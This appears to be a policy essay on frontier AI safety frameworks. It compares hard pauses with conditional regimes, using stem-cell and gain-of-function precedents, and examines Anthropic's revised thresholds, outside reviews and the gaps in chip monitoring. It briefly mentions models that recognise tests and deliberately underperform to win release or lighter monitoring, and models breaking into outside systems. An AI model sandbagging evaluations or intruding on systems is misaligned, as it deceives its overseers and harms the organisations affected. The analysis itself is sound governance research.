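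The creation of new cell lines, the narrow activity that Bush had meant to discourage, shifted abroad most clearly. *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (Moon and Cho, 2014) found that the American share of this work fell relative to American performance in the whole field, though only by about 6%. Between 2002 and 2005, the permissive countries' share of this work was nearly 18% higher than their share of the field. Some scientists in China, India and Brazil later told an interviewer that American reluctance had given them an opening. Karnofsky expects an AI company's rivals to benefit in the same way.

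Fear of falling behind also rested partly on a false report. As Moon and Cho recount, American scientists grew alarmed about the restrictions after a South Korean researcher, Hwang Woo-suk, announced, based on faked results, that he had made stem cells matched to individual patients.

The countries in the table most relevant to a hard stop on AI are those with constraints. Their scientists produced more than a quarter of the papers on other stem cells but only 11% of those on embryonic stem cells. A strict national rule thus reduced the work inside the country, and countries without one had a larger share of it. Some of that difference may reflect public opinion in the constrained countries rather than the law. We also can't tell from the shares how much research moved and how much never happened, because a country's share can rise when others do less.

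### The pause on dangerous virus research

In late 2011, scientists reported altering a deadly bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which suggested it might also spread between people. Critics feared that such a virus could escape and cause a pandemic. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes two halts that followed.

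The first pause was voluntary. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including those who had led the disputed work, agreed to stop this kind of experiment for 60 days. They later extended the pause to a year. Shortly before it ended, three leading researchers called for work to resume rather than wait indefinitely for every country to be ready. They said the conditions for resuming "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others."

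The US government imposed the second halt after its own laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples. On 17 October 2014, as NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) announced, it stopped new funding for experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. The rule was based on an experiment's expected result, so it applied before anyone had produced or tested the virus. The pause covered every federal agency, so scientists couldn't take a blocked project to another one. Agency heads could exempt work that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security."

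The pause stopped 21 projects, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* reports that ten of them later received exemptions. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department replaced this hard rule with a conditional one, under which it would review such projects one at a time.

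These numbers are weak evidence about relocation. They count projects that lost funding and projects that got it back, but not whether anyone did the other eleven experiments abroad or with private money. Scientists could legally have done either, because the pause applied only to government-funded work. Epstein notes that the policies that succeeded the pause have the same gap, and that closing it would require new regulations or a new law. The exemptions show that halted work can also continue if scientists persuade the authorities that it is urgent. An AI company could request an exemption on the same grounds, citing competition from China.

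### Coverage and detection

Defenders of hard stops reply that these examples all involve rules with gaps. American stem-cell researchers turned to donors and foreign partners because the policy allowed both, and virologists could have done the same. If a rule covered every place with enough chips, and violators were caught, the work could not move elsewhere.

The coverage half of the reply is fairly strong for new frontier training, because few places can do it. By the estimates in ChinaTalk's analysis, American laboratories have about 16 times the computing power of their Chinese competitors. If every American laboratory stopped, the Chinese ones could take over only about a sixteenth of the work, even if they dropped everything else. In the earlier sketch of displacement, such a stop would increase total risk only if the work became more than 16 times as risky when Chinese laboratories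 did it. Besides the sketch's other limits, this assumes that the American chips stay idle. If their owners could rent them to foreign developers, far more of the work could move, so a stop would have to cover the chips as well as the companies that used them.

Detection should also be easier for AI than it was for biology. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that about 21% of the gain-of-function experiments it examined used serial passaging, in which scientists grow a microbe in one host or culture after another and let it adapt. This needs no gene-editing equipment, so controls on that equipment would miss it. Frontier training runs have no comparable way to avoid using chips. Besides the chip tracking and inspections described earlier, Barnett and colleagues think governments could already watch for new chip factories being built. Only dozens of factories exist at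 the most advanced level.

The tools are much weaker against smaller training runs. Barnett and colleagues say that governments would need significant effort to decide which data centres to watch, and that methods for monitoring consumer computers don't yet have working prototypes. A run of 1,700 chips is far easier to overlook than one of 19,000, and better algorithms will further reduce the number of chips needed. Inspectors may also miss what a company does with a model it has already trained. *Certified Safe* lists unauthorised use inside the company among the main ways a developer might evade an approval system. A developer that used an existing model to automate its research could make a lot of progress without starting a large run.

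A stop cannot recall weights that have already been published, though it could prevent the release of stronger models. The world's stock of AI chips is also growing quickly. Barnett and colleagues cite forecasts of a hundredfold increase in computing power by 2030, and they want governments to start tracking chips soon because delay makes the task harder.

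## Do conditional regimes remove the incentives or hide them?

When a company polices its own hard stop, the one judgement it might distort is whether its model has crossed the line. A conditional rule makes it easier to admit that the model has, but the company must then also judge whether its safeguards are good enough. Some policies also let it consider how much danger its model adds to what rivals already pose, or whether it is far enough ahead to accept a delay. A convenient answer to any of these questions lets the work continue, so the pressure that Karnofsky felt over thresholds may have moved to these other judgements.

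### Are the safeguards good enough?

In the critics' illustration, if safeguards cost $200 million, testing has an expected cost of $60 million, which is low enough for the company to test. But the company could spend $20 million on weaker safeguards and call them adequate, which would cut the expected cost to $6 million and make it even more willing to test. Frequent testing under a conditional rule is therefore poor evidence that the rule reduces danger, since companies are most willing to test when the condition is easy to meet.

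Anthropic's conditions have become less specific. Version 2.0 of the RSP replaced a list of ASL-3 protections with a description of what the protections had to achieve. Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, calls for a "strong argument" from developers that the risk is low. Anthropic explains that it can't yet say in detail which tests or safeguards future models will need, which is probably true. It also concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

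Even a specific safeguard can fail without anyone noticing. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had missed, according to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company then raised its earlier assessment of the danger from known types of chemical and biological weapons. Nothing in this account suggests bad faith, but for most of a year Anthropic thought its safeguards were better than they were, and outsiders had no easy way to correct it.

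### Is the added risk small?

A company could use METR's 2023 escape clause only as a last resort, and had to admit that it was no longer scaling safely.

The emergency exception in the first RSP was narrower still. Williams and Freund recount that it was for cases such as a malicious developer about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent. Under version 2, it was enough that another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. In return, Anthropic said it would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

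Karnofsky points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the RSP always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers didn't keep similar ones. He accepts that people could easily think Anthropic had bound itself.

Williams and Freund think keeping the pause commitment and then invoking the clause would have been worse than dropping the commitment openly, because Anthropic would have had a perverse incentive to argue that its added risk was small even when it wasn't. In the critics' illustration, a company that wins this argument saves $2 billion. The company's argument would also rely on information about its own and its rivals' models that few outsiders could check.

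An honest argument about marginal risk can do harm too. Suppose five companies each have a model that could help a terrorist, who needs only one model without safeguards. The chance of an attack is 5% if at least one model lacks safeguards and 0.5% if all five have them. When the other four models lack safeguards, the fifth company adds no risk by leaving them off its own. Each company can truthfully say this, so the risk may stay at 5% even though they could cut it to 0.5% by acting together. Real models differ in ability, so a company's added risk is seldom exactly zero, and the company with the most capable model can least honestly make this argument.

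Version 3.4 keeps the marginal-risk argument but adds disclosure requirements. If Anthropic finds that the industry's total risk is high, and justifies going ahead partly by its own small share, it has to publish what it knows about its competitors' models and safeguards. It also has to explain what it gains by continuing and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. These requirements would make the argument much easier to criticise, but they apply only once Anthropic has decided that the total risk is high.

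OpenAI's 2025 framework has a clause closer to version 2 of the RSP. If a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change won't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

Meta built the comparison with competitors into its threshold. Under the framework it published in February 2025, Meta would stop development if a model could "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and Meta could not reduce the risk enough. Taken literally, a model would not meet that test if a competitor's product already made the same attack possible. This makes Meta's version the hardest for outsiders to monitor. OpenAI has to tell the public when it uses its clause, but Meta would have nothing to announce,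 because under its own definition the model would not have met the threshold.

### Who is ahead, and who decides?

Anthropic replaced the escape clause with three promises that depend on competitors, set out in Appendix A of version 3.4. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

| What has to be true | What Anthropic promises | What it must judge |
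|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon | To delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead | How soon is "soon", and how large a lead is "significant" |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that strong argument | To match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does | How well its competitors are protected |
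| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay | What copying it would cost |

Williams and Freund observe that this reverses the starting point. The old RSP began with strong safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if its competitors had weaker ones. The new one starts with weaker safeguards, and Anthropic adds to them if its competitors do or it has a clear lead. When Anthropic is unsure what its competitors are doing, it is therefore now held to the weaker safeguards instead of the stronger ones.

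There will usually be plenty of doubt about which company is ahead. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Amodei as saying that only a few months often separate the leading American companies. They also keep their best models private for part of that time. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026 and had not released by early November. A competitor would have needed to know about them to tell whether it was ahead of Anthropic that autumn, and Anthropic faces the same difficulty with its competitors' unreleased models.

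The second promise is also easy to escape, because a single careless or secretive competitor is enough to lift it. If four competitors each have an even chance of providing strong evidence of their safety, and the chances are independent, all four will provide it only about one time in 16. Irving's objection to promises to pause once others do also applies, since Anthropic would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals.

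The policy leaves these judgements to Anthropic. The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy and shares the final decisions with the chief executive. The officer is Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies, and will have to use its best judgement.

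Under the first promise, the company must spend its lead on safety until the lead is no longer significant, so it has a strong interest in whether its lead is judged significant. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, complained that Anthropic had commented "you can't do safety from second place" after the White House accord. A company that believes this has a reason to see its competitors as close behind, because it then owes no delay. Its belief that they are close would be hard to refute and might well be correct.

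Appendix A improves on the old clause in one respect, because two of the new promises commit Anthropic to raising its safeguards when its competitors do better. A company could have used the old clause only to lower its safeguards. If several companies made similar promises and let outsiders compare their safeguards, one company's improvement would put pressure on the rest to raise theirs.

### One threshold, four versions

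A company that writes its own threshold can change it. Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated AI research more than once since early 2025.

| Version | What the threshold covered | Anthropic's stated reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Two levels: fully automating an entry-level researcher's work (AI R&D-4), and dramatically speeding up AI progress (AI R&D-5) | To clarify which abilities need safeguards beyond ASL-3 |
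| 3.0 (February 2026) | One level: compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Part of the general rewrite |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | The same level, with a revised way of measuring it | To reflect the "underlying intent" better |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Progress at twice its normal pace, probably because of AI; steady or slowing progress doesn't count | To capture the start of dramatic self-improvement |

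The February revision invites the most suspicion. It removed AI R&D-4 a few weeks after the disputed finding that Opus 4.6 hadn't reached that level, along with the affirmative case Anthropic would have had to make if it had declared the level reached. Anthropic now recommends that the whole industry make a similar argument at a higher threshold, but doesn't promise to write one itself. Anthropic has since conceded that earlier or more measurable thresholds with milder requirements might be sensible, which is roughly what AI R&D-4 was.

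There is an innocent explanation for the later changes, which is that the pace of progress is difficult to define. Under version 3.4, Anthropic's models meet the threshold if they can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of progress doubles. If computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold. Two such years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so the pace has doubled when that gain takes only one year. Doubling the researchers' productivity isn't enough, since twice the input need not produce twice the progress.

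The pace must also be double both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Suppose progress used to run at 10 points a year and would have fallen to 5 without AI, because the easy improvements had run out. If AI keeps it at 10, the pace is double the first baseline but not the second, so the threshold hasn't been met. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might stay level rather than accelerate. A critic might answer that a laboratory in this position already depends on AI for half of its progress, which would be a good reason for extra care whatever the trend.

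The July revision took effect on the 8th, a week before the assessment date in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Although the timing looks convenient, the exception for steady progress did not matter, because progress sped up. METR found that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, the Indian Express reports. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Because the interval extends well below and well above a doubling, an honest company could have decided either way.

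thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that, on her reading of the findings and the RSP, Anthropic already appeared to have crossed the threshold. On 10 November, days after METR published them, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had. Zinner quotes the company as basing this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. A company trying to avoid the finding could have waited for clearer data, since the interval gave it an excuse.

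The declaration also required little new action from Anthropic. Before February, Karnofsky said, declaring AI R&D-5 would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down alone. By November it meant carrying out plans the company had already made, such as logging all critical development work and attempting ambitious security projects. Anthropic had reported one of them, better internal jailbreak testing, complete on 6 October. The critics would predict that companies declare more readily when declaring requires less of them. However, the models also improved a great deal in those nine months, so they may simply have reached the threshold.

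The consequences of the declaration are still unclear. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, concluded, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's research as a whole. But Anthropic's promises to delay apply only to highly capable models, and Zinner notes that the filing didn't specify which future models it referred to or when they would arrive. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether those promises are close to taking effect. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

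The threshold may soon change again. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic is considering an update to the RSP that would preserve human control over the development of frontier models. The update could make the policy stricter, but even then, a company that changes a rule just as it starts to apply will have to explain why.

A developer can also drop a danger from its list altogether. The old RSP kept cyber operations under active assessment, and Williams and Freund report that version 3.0 removed references to them without explanation. They suggest Anthropic may have concluded that hacking is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi understands that argument but finds the omission odd in practice. Over the same months, Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems and OpenAI declared Astra Critical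 in cybersecurity.

### What Anthropic has admitted since February

Karnofsky predicted that Anthropic would write more honestly about danger once an unwelcome conclusion no longer forced a pause. A comparison of the company's documents gives this prediction some support.

In its 2025 sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic argued that the risk of its models sabotaging people's work was "very low but not negligible", according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for the related danger of misaligned models (those pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

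According to the commentary on the August report, the rating for automated research stayed at "low", though Anthropic seemed less sure of it because its best tests had become too easy. But METR had described the February assessment as "very low". If that description is accurate, the rating for automated research had also risen.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also describes ways the company could be wrong about its models, which might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes or notice more often that they are being tested. Kumari explains in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that a model which recognises a test could deliberately underperform, perhaps to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces. Anthropic's report also covers an unreleased model, Model 2, and includes Claude's own review of the misalignment assessment.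 Publishing such a review is unusual, though it is hardly independent.

A higher rating could mean that Anthropic has become more candid or that its models have become more dangerous. The retroactive correction after the classifier gap is better evidence of candour, because the models from that period hadn't changed, only what Anthropic was willing or able to say about them. But one correction doesn't show how Anthropic would have handled the same discovery under the old rules.

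thezvi is less impressed. At several points, he says, Anthropic concedes a version of his objections and then reaches the same conclusions as if it hadn't. He approves of its covering both absolute and marginal risk, but faults its Long-Term Benefit Trust, the separate body that helps to oversee the company, for not using its power to request an external review.

### What the outside reviewers found

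Outsiders reviewed parts of both reports. METR had already judged that the February report's section on automated research reached the right conclusion but did not support it adequately.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR examined the August section on misalignment. They called their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions during that process. According to thezvi, the review questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

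The most revealing discrepancy between the public and private versions was in the August section on automated research. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) relays METR's account of the private version. There, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

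The public sentence was defensible, and most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by 15 July. Still, Anthropic expressed more doubt in private than in public, and its public position was the one that suited it. Fear of an automatic pause can't explain this, because the new RSP no longer required one. Anthropic may have been protecting trade secrets, trying not to alarm investors shortly before it sold shares, or just simplifying a technical point.

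Anthropic's published estimates did move closer to METR's later in the year. According to thezvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 or more, and one for a Haiku model put it at about 1.7. Anthropic warned in the prospectus it filed on 26 October that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened.

METR's separate study of AI research at Anthropic shows how much a reader still has to take on trust. Anthropic provided about eleven weeks of internal data and interviews with staff, but heavily redacted what METR published. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the details would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

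He may be right, but the same reasoning would justify secrecy about almost anything that shows AI research is accelerating. METR at least had no financial stake in agreeing. It is funded by donations and isn't paid for this work, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

Anthropic's rules set better terms for a full external review. The reviewer must have no financial interest in the company, receives the report with redactions only for legal reasons, and can publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. But Anthropic is required to commission such a review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that a reader couldn't judge its conclusions. Anthropic itself decides whether the model is highly capable. The chief executive, the scaling officer, the board or the Trust can each find that the report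 omits too much.

### Does candour reduce risk if nobody has to stop?

An honest warning makes the world safer only if somebody acts on it. Williams and Freund doubt that, if a company reported unacceptable risk but carried on, people would react as they would to a pause. A pause might persuade governments that the company meant what it said. If it only issues a report, they are left wondering why it is still training models if the danger is so serious.

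A simple comparison shows where supporters and critics of the new RSP disagree. Under the old kind of rule, let h be the chance that a company declares a danger it has found, and k the chance that it then keeps its promise to stop. Under the new kind, let c be the chance that it declares the danger, and a the chance that the declaration leads anyone to act, including the company itself. If the action does equal good in both cases, the new rule is better when:

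c × a > h × k

Suppose the company declares 30% of the time under the old rule and stops after half of those declarations, while under the new rule it declares 90% of the time. The new rule is then better if a declaration under it has more than about a 17% chance of leading to action. Karnofsky would put the chance of a stop after a declaration under the old rule close to zero, since he doubts that any frontier company would have slowed down much because of such a promise. Williams and Freund also thought a real pause unlikely. If they are right, even a small chance of action would make the new rule better. The employees who told Habryka that they were ready to pause would have put the chance of a stop under the old rule much higher.

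So far the evidence on (a) is thin. Governments have done little in response to Anthropic's reports, and the Trump administration has encouraged companies to police themselves. Anthropic's own behaviour is a better sign. Twenty days after declaring the threshold, it announced the year-end delay to its next big training run. Amodei described this as a proactive step, so the declaration may not have caused it. The RSP didn't require the delay, and Anthropic could have resumed at any time without breaking a rule.

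Candour can also have a perverse effect. If companies regularly publish reports of serious risk and nothing happens, readers may come to treat the reports as routine. Karnofsky worried that a lone pause would look like a false alarm, and repeated warnings from companies that never stop could look like false alarms too.

### What happens to each incentive

Anthropic now has little reason to avoid testing, because a bad result no longer forces it to halt. However, it still promises to delay highly capable models while it has a clear lead, and to delay them until it matches the protections of safer competitors. Both promises would give it a reason not to find its own model highly capable. At companies whose rules still require a delay until safeguards are ready, the incentive to avoid testing is weaker than under a hard stop, but it grows with the time the safeguards would take. If nobody knows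 how to build them, the incentive is as strong as under a hard stop.

Companies are still reluctant to declare a threshold, but the reluctance takes a different form. Anthropic declared the AI research threshold when it could plausibly have denied reaching it, which suggests that removing the pause helped. But customers, investors and regulators still read its reports, and the difference between "not yet" and "plausible" shows that wording can soften a finding without completely hiding it. Competition also matters more under the new rules, because a company can justify going ahead by pointing to its rivals.

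Judgements about safeguards, added risk and the size of a lead are harder for outsiders to check than a test score. They depend on details of defences that companies have good reason to keep secret, and on models that competitors haven't released. A company can get all of them wrong in its own favour without breaking its policy or lying.

Outside reviewers with access to private documents can uncover some of what is hidden. METR found the difference between the two versions of the August report within three months because it had read both. If every frontier developer had to give the same reviewer this access, the reviewer could compare their unreleased models and safeguards. It could then judge claims about added risk or a lead over competitors, which no single company has enough information to settle.
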